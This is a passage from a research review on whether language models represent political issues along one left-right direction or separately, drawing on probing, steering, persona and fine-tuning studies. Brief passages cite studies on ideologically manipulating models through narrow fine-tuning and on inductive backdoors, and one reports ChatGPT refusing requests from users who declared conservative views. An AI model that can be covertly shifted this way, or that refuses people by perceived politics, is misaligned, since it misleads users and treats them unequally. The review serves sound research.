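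One feature that Tam found inside Llama 3.1 combines abortion with guns, and another combines crime with inflation. Neither pair fits neatly into one domain, but each makes sense as a pair of subjects that one party raises together. Researchers chose the categories of economic, social, foreign-policy and identity issues, and a model could divide political issues differently.

### The missing transfer matrix

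No published study seems to have trained a probe on each of several political issues and tested every probe on all the others.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* ran this test on three non-political domains in two models with about 32 billion parameters each, and the results differed sharply between properties. Probes for a text's methodology mostly transferred well, although for the weakest pair of domains the AUC was 0.83 in OLMo and only 0.58 in Qwen. Probes for a text's use of numbers performed near chance on most domains they were not trained on. A matrix of transfer results for political issues could therefore support either a common direction or separate ones.

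Research on stance detection usually measures whether a text supports a given target, which is different from whether it leans left or right. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025) surveys many attempts to train a classifier on one target and apply it to another, normally with the labels "favour", "against" and "none". A person who favours gun control is probably on the left, but a person who favours an abortion ban is probably on the right. A classifier that transfers between these targets may therefore have learned to recognise approval rather than political leaning. To use such data, researchers would first have to relabel each target so that the same label always means the political left. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) instead looks at individual neurons and distinguishes those that matter for politics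 in general from those tied to one topic.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) contains 450 policy questions, 90 each on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. Each has a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. GPT-4.1 wrote them and US annotators checked them all. They could fill a five-by-five transfer matrix, although with only 90 questions per domain, noise would make it hard to measure angles. None of the domains covers identity issues, so researchers would need to write new questions about race and gender.

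## Spillover when a model is steered or given a persona

Steering experiments can show whether moving a model along one political direction changes its output on other subjects, which probes alone can't. The experiments so far suggest that a general left-right direction affects text on many subjects, and that the angle between two directions helps predict how much steering along one affects the other. But these angles change when a prompt gives the model a persona (a viewpoint or character to adopt). None of the experiments below steers a model on one policy issue and measures its position on another, so the evidence about spillover between economic, social and other issues is still indirect.

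### What an intervention adds

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Suppose an activation contains a tax position and an abortion position as two separate numbers, but later layers use only the tax number when the model writes about either subject. Probes would find a perpendicular direction for each issue, so the issues would look separate. Yet steering along the tax direction would change text on both subjects, and steering along the abortion direction would change nothing. The head in layer 26 of Llama 2 may be a real example. It predicted lawmakers' scores well, but steering the late layers had no effect on essays.

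Spillover is also a language model's closest equivalent to Converse's dynamic constraint, in which a change of mind on one issue causes a change on another. To interpret it, researchers need to know how much steering changed the model's answers on the target issue. If steering on taxes moves a model's answers on abortion by 2 percentage points and its answers on taxes by 4, half of the effect carries over. If the answers on taxes move by 40 points, only a twentieth does. When researchers report only the 2 points, readers can't tell whether the issues are separate or the intervention was weak.

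### One direction in three tasks

Kim and colleagues steered models' essays, and Tam removed or amplified a partisan axis in text completions. In the 2025 conference paper that preceded the master's thesis described earlier, Zhang asked whether steering along directions learned from lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores also affects other political tasks. Zhang steered between 8 and 96 attention heads in 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, at seven strengths from −30 (left) to 30 (right).

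The first task was to detect political bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 one-sentence statements in the names of members of Congress, 40 on each of six subjects: abortion, the border wall, transgender people's access to bathrooms, military aid to Ukraine, military aid to Israel, and humanitarian aid to Gaza. The steered models then judged whether each statement leaned liberal or conservative. The table gives the correlation between steering strength and the average label. A negative value means steering left made the model call more statements conservative.

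| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

(The numerical coding in the paper's methods section would reverse these signs, but the table's caption and a diagram of Llama 2's labels support this reading.)

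With 32 steered heads, Llama 2 labeled most statements conservative at a steering strength of −30 (left) and most of the same statements liberal at 30 (right). Zhang interprets this to mean that steering moves the model's own position and that the model labels everything else relative to it. Llama 3.1 mostly did the reverse, labeling more statements liberal when Zhang steered it left. One possible reason is that steering left makes the word "liberal" itself a more likely answer.

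These correlations overstate how precise the results are. Each one summarises only seven averages, so it has to be above about 0.75 or below about −0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and ten of the fifteen meet that threshold. A correlation near 1 shows that the labels changed steadily with steering strength, but the change could still be small.

The six subjects include social issues and foreign policy, but Zhang pooled all six, so the experiment does not show whether one direction affects both equally. The 240 statements are public, and a simple next step would be to analyze the 40 on abortion and the 40 on aid to Ukraine separately.

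In another task, Llama 2 had to rewrite the same statements in neutral language. GPT-5 rated the rewrites as further left when Zhang steered the model left and further right when Zhang steered it right. In an example about transgender rights, the left-steered version added "systemic oppression" to a statement that had not mentioned it. The right-steered version somewhat emphasized individual privacy and then became incoherent.

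Zhang reports that steering left had less effect than steering right in bias detection, but gives no figures for the difference. In rewriting, steering left usually produced coherent progressive text, while steering right often made the text less fluent. Zhang attributes both differences to the models' training. They would make sense if the models start somewhat left of centre, because steering left would then change little and steering right would take the models further from the text they usually produce.

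A political direction can affect more than political positions. In the later thesis, Zhang added the direction learned from text to Janus-Pro, a model that generates images, and reports that it changed the people and the visual style in the pictures. Such a direction probably includes much of what the model associates with liberals and conservatives besides their policies.

### Why voting was hard to steer

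Zhang uses the result of the remaining task to argue for several political structures. The models received 40 questions about whether a liberal or a conservative would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Zhang limited the steering strength to 20 in either direction because stronger steering often made the answers incoherent.

Steering hardly affected the liberal persona, which chose Biden almost every time in all three models. With the conservative persona, Llama 3.1 moved towards Biden when Zhang steered it left and towards Trump when Zhang steered it right. Llama 2 moved the other way, and Qwen barely moved. Zhang suggests that voting may depend on a different dimension from political discourse, perhaps one related to demographics or social identity. Zhang also suggests that training with human feedback may have made the models harder to steer on elections.

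The liberal persona is weak evidence for either explanation, because the prompt nearly determines the answer. Suppose a model gives Biden a probability of 99.9%, and steering lowers the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two candidates' probabilities, by 3. Biden's probability falls to 98%, and the model still names him every time. The same change would lower a probability of 50% to 5%. Counting which name the model chooses can hide a real effect that measuring the log odds would reveal.

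Llama 2's result with the conservative persona is harder to attribute to a weak intervention, because the answers did change. When steered to the right, Llama 2 called more statements liberal in bias detection and made the conservative voter more likely to choose Biden. Llama 3.1 showed the opposite pattern in both tasks, at least with most numbers of heads. Zhang points out this similarity between the tasks. It fits a common structure better than separate ones. A right-steered Llama 2 may place whatever it is asked about further to the left, including the voter in the prompt. Qwen fits less well, since its bias labels moved but its votes did not.

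Even a clear failure on voting would be weak evidence that a model represents policy issues separately. Choosing a candidate is a different task from taking a position on abortion or taxes, and a model could use one political axis for all policy issues while predicting votes from the party labels in the prompt.

### One direction and two political scores

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of steering on separate economic and social scores. It used the Political Compass Test, in which respondents agree or disagree with 62 propositions. Of these, 17 count towards an economic left-right score and 45 towards a social libertarian-authoritarian score.

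The researchers used 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B. The best head's probe was right 90% of the time. They then steered a quarter of the model's heads, using the difference between the average activations for the two groups of texts. In English, this shifted the model's answers in the intended direction with all 11 prompt wordings.

The same English direction also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but in Turkish, Romanian and French, steering to the left, the right or both produced many unusable answers. At the strength used for the main English result, steering to the left produced an average of 32.8 unusable answers in Turkish, compared with 0.6 without steering. The figures were 1.4 in English and 1.1 in Slovenian, so the results in those two languages are the most reliable.

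Gurgurov and colleagues plot the economic and social scores but do not report how far each moved, so it is unclear whether steering affected them equally. Even with exact figures, a point on one scale would not be equivalent to a point on the other. Both scales run from −10 to 10, but the test adds up a different number of questions for each, with different weights, and divides the economic total by 8 and the social total by 19.5.

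Equal movement would not show that the model has one direction either. In the earlier example, steering along the left-right score moved both positions equally even though the model's economic and social directions were fully separate. If the conservative training texts were instead higher by 2 on economics and by 1 on social issues, the steering direction would be (2, 1), and the same model's economic position would move twice as far as its social position. A better test would be to learn a direction from economic texts alone and measure how much steering along it moves the social score.

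The unsteered answers are weak evidence that the two scores can move separately. Gurgurov and colleagues compared all 91 pairs among 14 languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, 19 pairs differed significantly on the social score and only two on the economic score. Changing the language seems to affect social answers more, but the social score may also be less noisy because it is based on more questions.

### Angles predict spillover between everyday concepts

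The clearest evidence that angles matter for steering comes from mostly nonpolitical concepts. Kozlowski and Boutyline compared the 32 semantic axes discussed earlier with a survey of 1,750 Americans, who rated 360 words, such as "army" and "city", on scales such as soft-hard and beautiful-ugly.

The more similar the directions of two axes inside the model, the more strongly people's ratings on the two scales were correlated. If people tend to rate beautiful things as soft, for example, the model's beautiful-ugly and soft-hard axes should point in similar directions. These correlations compare average ratings across words, while political constraint is a correlation across people. So the result suggests that the model's geometry reflects common associations, but it doesn't directly show that political constraint would appear the same way.

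To measure spillover from steering, the researchers then added one axis to the activations of a word, such as "piano", and asked the model which end of another scale it associated with the word. They changed only the word's tokens, so steering could affect the answer only through how the model represented the word. Steering a word towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it soft. The cosine similarity between two axes strongly predicted the direction and size of the spillover.

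Spillover was much smaller in Llama 3.1 70B than in Llama 3.2 3B, but steering also had about ten times less effect on the scale the researchers targeted. The smaller spillover therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model keeps its concepts more separate. The researchers conclude that it is more resistant to steering in general. They also found that many effects in a small Qwen model looked close to zero only because the probabilities were already close to 0% or 100%. The pattern disappeared when they measured changes on a logarithmic scale. Both problems could affect Zhang's voting task.

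If political issues behave in the same way, their cosine similarities should predict spillover between them. Hu and colleagues found a similarity of 0.17 between economic equality and civil liberty in Llama3-8B. If the two directions have the same length and the model's answers respond equally to both, steering on economics should shift answers on civil issues about a sixth as much as answers on economic issues. This prediction is easy to test, but the similarity comes from a single pair of domains and may be mostly noise.

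### How a persona changes the angles

The angles between a model's directions can change. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (*Persona Perspectives*, 2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, and compared the results with two neutral conditions. In each condition, they recorded the model's activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 semantic axes from pairs of opposites. They then measured where each word fell on the liberal-conservative and good-bad axes.

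The correlation between the two positions was 0.02 without a persona and 0.21 when the model was instructed to respond as a helpful assistant. Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (correlation 0.75). The relation reversed under the conservative persona, with words closer to "conservative" also closer to "good" (correlation 0.79).

The axes themselves also turned. The table shows some of the largest changes in cosine similarity.

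| Ends of the two axes | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and "us" (as opposed to "them") | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Liberal and good | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Collective and successful | 0.38 | between 0.02 and 0.07 |
| Hard and conservative | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Hard and strong | 0.26 | 0.55 |

The liberal-conservative axis changed most, followed by collective-individual, soft-hard and feminine-masculine. Changes on the feminine-masculine axis were smaller: "feminine" was slightly closer to "us" under the liberal persona (0.19), and "masculine" was slightly closer to "strong" under the conservative one (0.18). Kozlowski and colleagues note that these themes are familiar from research on American partisans, who differ most in how they feel about the two parties but also in how much they emphasize equality, individualism, strictness and care.

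Other models changed in much the same way. The researchers repeated the analysis in eight models from four families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model and each of the 528 pairs of axes, they subtracted the cosine similarity under the conservative persona from the one under the liberal persona. These differences correlated at 0.84 on average between models. They also correlated at 0.64 on average with the differences between two sets of word vectors, one trained only on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other only on conservative ones. The changes are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model's training, and they resemble real differences between partisan texts.

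The new angles also help predict what steering does. The correlation between cosine similarity and spillover was highest when the researchers used the angles from the same persona:

| Source of the angles | Spillover under the liberal persona | Spillover under the conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

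The opposite persona's angles still predicted spillover fairly well, so the two personas share much of their geometry. But where two axes were closer under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, steering along one usually affected the other more under the liberal persona. Across 1,056 combinations of steered and rated axes, the difference in closeness between personas correlated at 0.69 with the difference in steering effect. The test is limited because the researchers steered the last token of the prompt, which directly produces the answer. Steering there may partly promote answer words with similar meanings without changing how the model represents the word it is rating.

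### What changing angles mean for political issues

A persona could make two issues look related even if the model represents positions on them separately. Suppose an activation has three numbers: a tax position, an abortion position and approval. Without a persona, the tax direction is (1, 0, 0) and the abortion direction is (0, 1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0. A conservative persona adds approval of the right-wing side of each issue, so the directions become (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). Their cosine similarity rises to 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. Under a liberal persona, the approval numbers would be −0.5 and the similarity would again be 0.2. In this example, the directions overlap only because both include approval of the persona's own side, so the overlap disappears when the persona is removed.

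We don't know whether this happens for real issues, because Kozlowski and colleagues built their axes from words and did not include taxation, abortion or any other policy. The possibility still matters for earlier results. Kim and colleagues asked their models to produce statements by named politicians, which is close to asking for a persona, so their left-right direction could partly reflect whose viewpoint the model is about to adopt. Zhang took directions from similar prompts and used them with a liberal or conservative persona in the voting task. The model's geometry may have been different there, which might explain some of the weak results.

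Kozlowski and colleagues come closer to policy positions in a separate experiment on truth and morality. They trained probes without a persona on uncontroversial statements, such as facts about films, then applied them to controversial statements under each persona. The moral statements covered 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. For conservative moral positions, the three kinds of probe gave median probabilities of "acceptable" from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

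Since the probes stayed the same, the activations for the statements must have moved. But the probes remained about as accurate as before on ordinary moral questions, and many conservative factual claims still registered as false under the conservative persona. The model also rarely denied climate change when it answered as a conservative. A persona thus seems to move some positions much more than others. The published results combine the topics, so they don't show whether positions on labour unions and abortion move together.

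A study that measures angles between political issues should therefore state which persona the model has, and repeat the measurements with a liberal persona, a conservative persona and no persona. A model may lean politically even without a persona. With no system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones, although its liberal-conservative and good-bad axes were nearly perpendicular.

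### Correcting for overlap

Overlapping directions make it hard to change one value without affecting others. Pan and colleagues, who estimated directions for four values in climate debates, propose a correction based on the matrix of cosine similarities between the directions. A similarity of 0.7 means that adding one unit of one direction also moves the activation 0.7 units along the other.

The correction adds some of the other directions with negative signs, so that the unwanted movements cancel. In the toy model from the first section, the tax direction is (3, 1), the abortion direction is (1, 3), and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Adding the tax direction raises the tax score by 10 and the abortion score by 6. The corrected vector is:

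1.5625 × (3, 1) − 0.9375 × (1, 3) = (3.75, −1.25)

With the probe weights from the same example, this vector raises the tax score by 3 × 3.75 − 1.25 = 10 and the abortion score by 3.75 − 3 × 1.25 = 0. The multipliers, 3.75 and −1.25, come from inverting the matrix of overlaps. The same calculation works for any number of directions, as long as none is a linear combination of the others.

Pan and colleagues tested the correction on Llama 3.2 3B with 200 climate questions. The four values were accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and concern for future generations. Another language model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and judged which emphasized a given value more. A result of 50% means no change. The net effect is the result for the targeted value minus the average result for the other three.

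| Steering directions | Intended value | Other values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that stress a value, uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Prompts that stress a value, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |
| Probes, uncorrected | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 points |

The correction more than doubled the net effect, mostly by making answers put less emphasis on the other values than unsteered answers did. Before the correction, the other values were at 49.4%, so steering had not increased them on average, even though the directions overlapped strongly. Afterwards they fell further below 50%, while the intended value rose by less than 2 points. When the intended value was concern for future generations, it was at only 48.8% even after the correction. The judge may also have treated emphasis as a trade-off, since an answer of limited length that says more about accuracy has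 less room for social justice. If so, the measure could miss some of the spillover.

The correction improved every type of overlapping direction in all three models tested, but the gains were smaller in the two larger models, at 2.4 to 4.7 points. A prompt telling the model to emphasise a value had a net effect of 16.9 points, which was not significantly different from the effect of corrected steering.

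### What perpendicular probes leave open

Pan and colleagues describe a gap between detecting a value and controlling it. Their probe directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, while their preferred steering directions overlapped strongly. The probe and steering directions for the same value had a cosine similarity of only 0.01 to 0.09. The paper calls the probe directions "causally inert", but its table contradicts this, because their net effect was almost the same as that of the uncorrected steering directions. A fairer conclusion is that both had a small effect, and that the steering directions worked better after the correction.

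Part of the gap arises because the probes detected whether a question involved a value, not whether an answer stressed it. But probes can also hide a shared component when both methods look for the same thing. Suppose an activation has three numbers: a general left-right position, a tax position and an abortion position. The differences between the average right-wing and left-wing statements are (2, 1, 0) on taxes and (2, 0, 1) on abortion. Within each side, the general position has a variance of 20, and the other two have a variance of 1. If the three numbers vary independently, the best probe divides each difference by its variance, as in the example of slant and formality:

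| Issue | Difference of means | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | (2, 1, 0) | (0.1, 1, 0) |
| Abortion | (2, 0, 1) | (0.1, 0, 1) |
| Cosine similarity between the issues | 0.8 | 0.01 |

The probes are almost perpendicular, although the two issues share most of the difference between left and right. Each probe mainly uses the issue-specific number because that number is less noisy. Steering along the difference of means for taxes moves the general position about nine times as far as an equally long push along the tax probe. If later layers use the general position when the model writes about abortion, only steering along the difference of means will produce much spillover.

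Perpendicular probes are good evidence that researchers can read issues separately, but much weaker evidence that the model uses them separately. This objection does not apply in the same way to the 0.17 that Hu and colleagues reported, because they took it from principal components, not trained probes. Prompts that stress a viewpoint can also lead to the opposite mistake by making unrelated directions look alike.

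The correction could help distinguish the three hypotheses about political issues. If taxation and abortion share a single direction, the correction is impossible because any change along that direction affects both. If each issue has a specific component that the model uses, the corrected tax direction should change what the model writes about taxes but not what it writes about abortion. If the issues also have a shared component, the uncorrected tax direction should change both. Researchers would need to measure both effects in log odds and compare them with the effects of random directions of the same length.

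## Fine-tuning on one issue and measuring the others

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of new examples, which changes its weights. When researchers fine-tune a model on one political subject, its answers on other subjects usually shift the same way, left or right, and sometimes by nearly as much. The subjects are therefore connected in some way, but not necessarily by a common left-right direction. Fine-tuning may instead make the model answer like the kind of person who would give the training answers.

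### Training on a single subject

Researchers train one copy of a model on left-wing answers about one issue, such as race, and another copy on right-wing answers to the same questions. They then ask both copies about taxes, guns and science. If the model stored its positions on each issue independently, training on race would not change its positions on the other issues.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, found that fine-tuning a model on one political topic also changed its positions on others. They built IdeoINST, a data set of about 6,000 questions on crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question. Before training on one topic, the researchers removed questions that also touched on any of the others. After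 training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly to the right on science, and 100 examples were enough to shift a model across topics. GPT-4 also rated the models' answers, so part of the shift could reflect partisan phrasing rather than a change of position, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* left out one of four broad domains and trained on the other three. On the omitted domain, the gap between Qwen's Democratic-trained and Republican-trained versions was about two-thirds of its usual size with one prompt format and more than four-fifths with another. The effect transferred less consistently in other model families. Training on three domains should produce more transfer than training on one, for the same reason that a probe trained on nine issues transfers better than one trained on a single issue.

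Fine-tuning a model on one issue may change its answers on others for reasons that aren't political. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) fine-tuned a model on survey questions about one topic at a time, and its answers then matched people's answers more closely on nearly all the other topics. The model may have learned which opinions go together, or only how survey respondents spread their answers over the options. It helps to compare a copy trained on left-wing answers with one trained on right-wing answers, because anything both copies learn equally cancels out.

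### From economics and music to criminal justice

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, made this comparison with training data that was much less political. They wrote 200 economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base, and answered each from the right, from the left and in a balanced way, all in dry academic prose. They also wrote 100 questions about musical taste. The right-coded answers expressed a preference for country music, and the left-coded ones for hip-hop, pop and indie. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 separately on each set of answers.

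GPT-4.1 also rated the political lean of the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table shows the average change from the original model, so negative numbers are shifts to the right.

| Category | Economics, right | Economics, left | Economics, balanced | Music, right | Music, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 | −0.27 | +0.20 |
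| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 | −0.31 | +0.13 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Moral questions | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 | −0.16 | +0.17 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 | −0.14 | +0.15 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 | −0.18 | +0.14 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 | +0.12 |
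| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 | −0.20 | +0.11 |
| Average | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 | −0.22 | +0.15 |

On 25 new economics questions, the right-trained model moved by −0.23 and the left-trained one by +0.26. The average shift on other subjects was therefore almost nine-tenths as large for the right-trained model and three-quarters as large for the left-trained one. If fine-tuning worked like steering along an economic direction, the cosine similarities between that direction and those for the other subjects would have to be about 0.75 to 0.9. The only comparable figure for political domains is the 0.17 that Hu and colleagues found between economic and civil issues. The gap may exist because GPT-4.1 differs from the much smaller Llama model they studied, or because fine-tuning changes more than a model's position on one issue.

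Fine-tuning on the balanced answers also moved the model slightly to the right, possibly because economics lessons without an obvious slant still lean right compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. The average shifts relative to the balanced model, rather than the original, are −0.15 for right-wing economics and +0.25 for left-wing economics.

As a negative control, Graham and colleagues used 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The economics models' political scores barely changed on these questions, so the judge was not labeling everything they wrote conservative or liberal. But answers on these topics have little political content to score. On the same questions, a model trained on pseudoscientific food advice moved by 0.59 on a scale from scientific to credulous, so fine-tuning can change such answers a great deal,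 but the scale must measure the right property to detect it.

The political shifts do not depend on the judge. When the models had to choose between left-coded and right-coded options in 159 questions, the left-trained economics model chose the left-coded option 84% of the time, the balanced one 60% and the right-trained one 23%. But some of the effect concerns the words "left" and "right" more than political opinions. When asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, the right-trained model chose right 49% of the time and the left-trained model 36%.

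### Five examples in a prompt

Graham and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. They put five of the economics questions and answers in its prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics.

| | Shift on economics | Average shift on the other ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing answers, fine-tuned | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Right-wing answers, in the prompt | −0.22 | −0.01 |
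| Left-wing answers, fine-tuned | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Left-wing answers, in the prompt | +0.22 | +0.15 |

The researchers conclude that prompting is an easy way to predict which direction fine-tuning will move a model. This holds for left-wing answers but much less for right-wing ones. Putting right-wing answers about economics in the prompt moved the model's position on criminal justice 0.11 to the left, while fine-tuning on such answers moved it 0.31 to the right.

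The second row of the table is some of the best evidence here for separate issue positions. With right-wing examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 gave right-wing answers on economics, but its answers on other issues hardly changed, even though it was instructed to carry the perspective over. That would be difficult if all its answers depended on a single left-right position. However, OpenAI's earlier training may have suppressed conservative answers about crime or the environment more than those about taxes, and five examples may not be enough to overcome that training. Consistent with this explanation, the researchers find that the gap between fine-tuning and prompting is largest for outputs that safety training would normally suppress.

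### Subjects that hardly moved or moved the wrong way

The results look less uniform on OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Graham and colleagues measured how much closer a model's answers were to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. The figure was 0.05 for the original model, 0.01 after fine-tuning on right-wing economics and 0.07 after fine-tuning on left-wing economics.

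Most of the change came from a few topics. In the 2020 survey, the left-trained model scored 0.21 on guns and the right-trained one scored −0.03. On economic inequality, they scored 0.14 and 0.00. But on race, automation and trust in science, the two models scored within 0.01 of each other. The measure can't exceed the distance between the two parties' answers, so scores can't change much on topics where Democrats and Republicans agree. That may explain the result for automation, but it is a less plausible explanation for race.

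The same right-trained model did change on race when it answered in its own words. When it was asked what it thought about Black people, a judge classed 45% of its answers as extreme, compared with 70% for Jewish people. It gave no extreme answers about gay marriage or women in leadership, and the original model gave none on any of the eight subjects tested. Whether economics and race look connected therefore depends on whether researchers use multiple-choice or open questions.

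A replication with Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google, supports the left-wing result better than the right-wing one. On the judge's scale, training on left-wing economics moved Gemma left (+0.09) and training on right-wing economics moved it right (−0.04), but balanced economics moved it further right (−0.06). The forced-choice results were clearer, with Gemma choosing the left-coded option 39% of the time before training, 32% after balanced economics and 21% after right-wing economics. Training on right-coded music moved Gemma right on cultural taste (−0.17) and education (−0.15) but left on criminal justice (+0.07) and non-Western politics (+0.10). A single left-right direction would not easily produce these opposite shifts.

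The effect of fine-tuning may also depend on how close a question is to the training subject. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations and found smaller ideological shifts on questions more distant in meaning from that subject.

### An inferred speaker

For another of the music models, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 150 answers by a snobbish lover of classical music. The model moved to the right on personal relationships (−0.19) but to the left on non-Western politics (+0.10) and the environment (+0.08). The researchers explain this by saying that a snobbish music professor does not fit neatly with right-wing politics. On this view, the model learns from the training answers what kind of person is speaking, then gives the opinions that person would probably hold.

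Other narrow data sets produce similar effects, including two that contain no policy positions. In their post on *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues describe a model trained to use 19th-century names for birds. It then behaved as if it were the 19th century on other subjects too, and gave the number of US states as 38. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

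An inferred speaker can produce spillover even when a model represents every issue separately. Suppose a model has learned about three kinds of speaker:

| Speaker | Taxes | Abortion | Weight before training | Weight after training on right-wing tax answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | right | right | 30% | 60% |
| Libertarian | right | left | 20% | 40% |
| Liberal | left | left | 50% | 0% |

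Before training, the model gives a right-wing answer on abortion 30% of the time. Training on the tax answers rules out the liberal and leaves the conservative and the libertarian in their original 30:20 ratio, so the figure rises to 60%. If those two had started with equal weights of 25%, it would rise from 25% to 50%. The model can produce this rise without a common direction for taxes and abortion, as long as it has learned which opinions the same people tend to hold, which is constraint in Converse's sense.

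The effect of tone gives this explanation some further support. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-wing economics answers in a chatbot's friendly style but kept the content the same, the average shift on other subjects shrank from −0.20 to −0.13. A friendly chatbot sounds less like a conservative than an economist with firm views does. But the rewritten answers may also have changed the model's economic positions less, and the published tables don't report how far those positions moved.

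The two explanations could both be true. A model might represent the speaker as a direction, and Kozlowski and colleagues found that a persona can change the angles between other directions.

### When sports teams moved politics in no clear direction

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tried to give a model clues only about a speaker's region. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B on 99 examples that named a favourite team from the American South, and another on 98 examples that named favourite teams from coastal states. He expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

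Both models changed in much the same way. When rating their support for nine causes, parties and policies from 0 to 9, both gave gun rights and abortion higher ratings than the original model did. Their ratings were also more spread out, and their explanations were often incoherent or contradicted the ratings. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions of any kind, since the original model usually responded that it had none, or that it may have made them less coherent.

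A study that trained only the Southern model could have reported its stronger support for gun rights as a conservative shift, which is why the paired design matters. Graham and colleagues correctly cite the paper as showing that sports preferences shift political beliefs, but the shift was not clearly partisan.

It is also weak evidence against the speaker explanation, because a list of team names may reveal too little about the speaker. Some language models do connect teams with politics. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that when users said they were fans of the Dallas Cowboys, a football team with one of the most conservative fan bases, ChatGPT refused requests in much the same pattern as it did for declared conservatives. However, that test stated the user's team in the prompt and covered a different model.

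### General and topic-specific neurons

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Jiayi Zhang, Shu Yang and colleagues looked for the cause of spillover inside fine-tuned models. They studied neurons in the feed-forward networks, the parts of a transformer's layers that process each token separately. Each neuron computes one number per token.

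For each of the six IdeoINST topics, the researchers fine-tuned a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of a model. They ran the same questions and answers through both versions and gave every neuron a score:

score = √(average over tokens of (activation in the right-leaning version − activation in the left-leaning version)²)

If a neuron's activations differ by 1, 0, 2 and 1 on four tokens, its score is √(6 ÷ 4), or about 1.22. For each topic, the researchers listed the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. They called neurons that appeared on all six lists general political neurons, and they called the remaining neurons on each list specific to that topic. General neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons, and each topic's specific neurons made up about 0.65%.

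About 87% of each list also appears on the other five. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 such neurons, and if the six lists were unrelated, we would expect less than one neuron to be on all of them.

To test what the neurons do, the researchers used a technique called activation patching. While the original models ran, the researchers copied in activations from right-leaning versions. The original models mostly leaned left. Copying the general neurons' activations moved answers to the right across the topics. Copying those of one topic's specific neurons moved answers on that topic much more than on the others. The pattern was similar in all four models, two Llama and two Qwen. At face value, these results fit a shared component alongside issue-specific ones.

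### What the neuron lists can't show

A neuron can be on all six lists without having one political direction, because the score squares each difference and so ignores its sign. For example, a neuron that is higher by 1 in the right-leaning version for race and lower by 1 in the right-leaning version for the economy gets the same score on both topics. It would count as general even though it separates left from right in opposite ways. As with Nourji's rankings of attention heads, the same units can carry different directions.

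The score also doesn't account for how much a neuron normally varies, so a neuron whose activations are always large can differ a lot between any two fine-tuned models, whatever they learned. Most of the listed neurons are in the top layers, close to where the model chooses the next word, so many may concern wording. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, steering attention heads in the late layers did not change the slant of essays.

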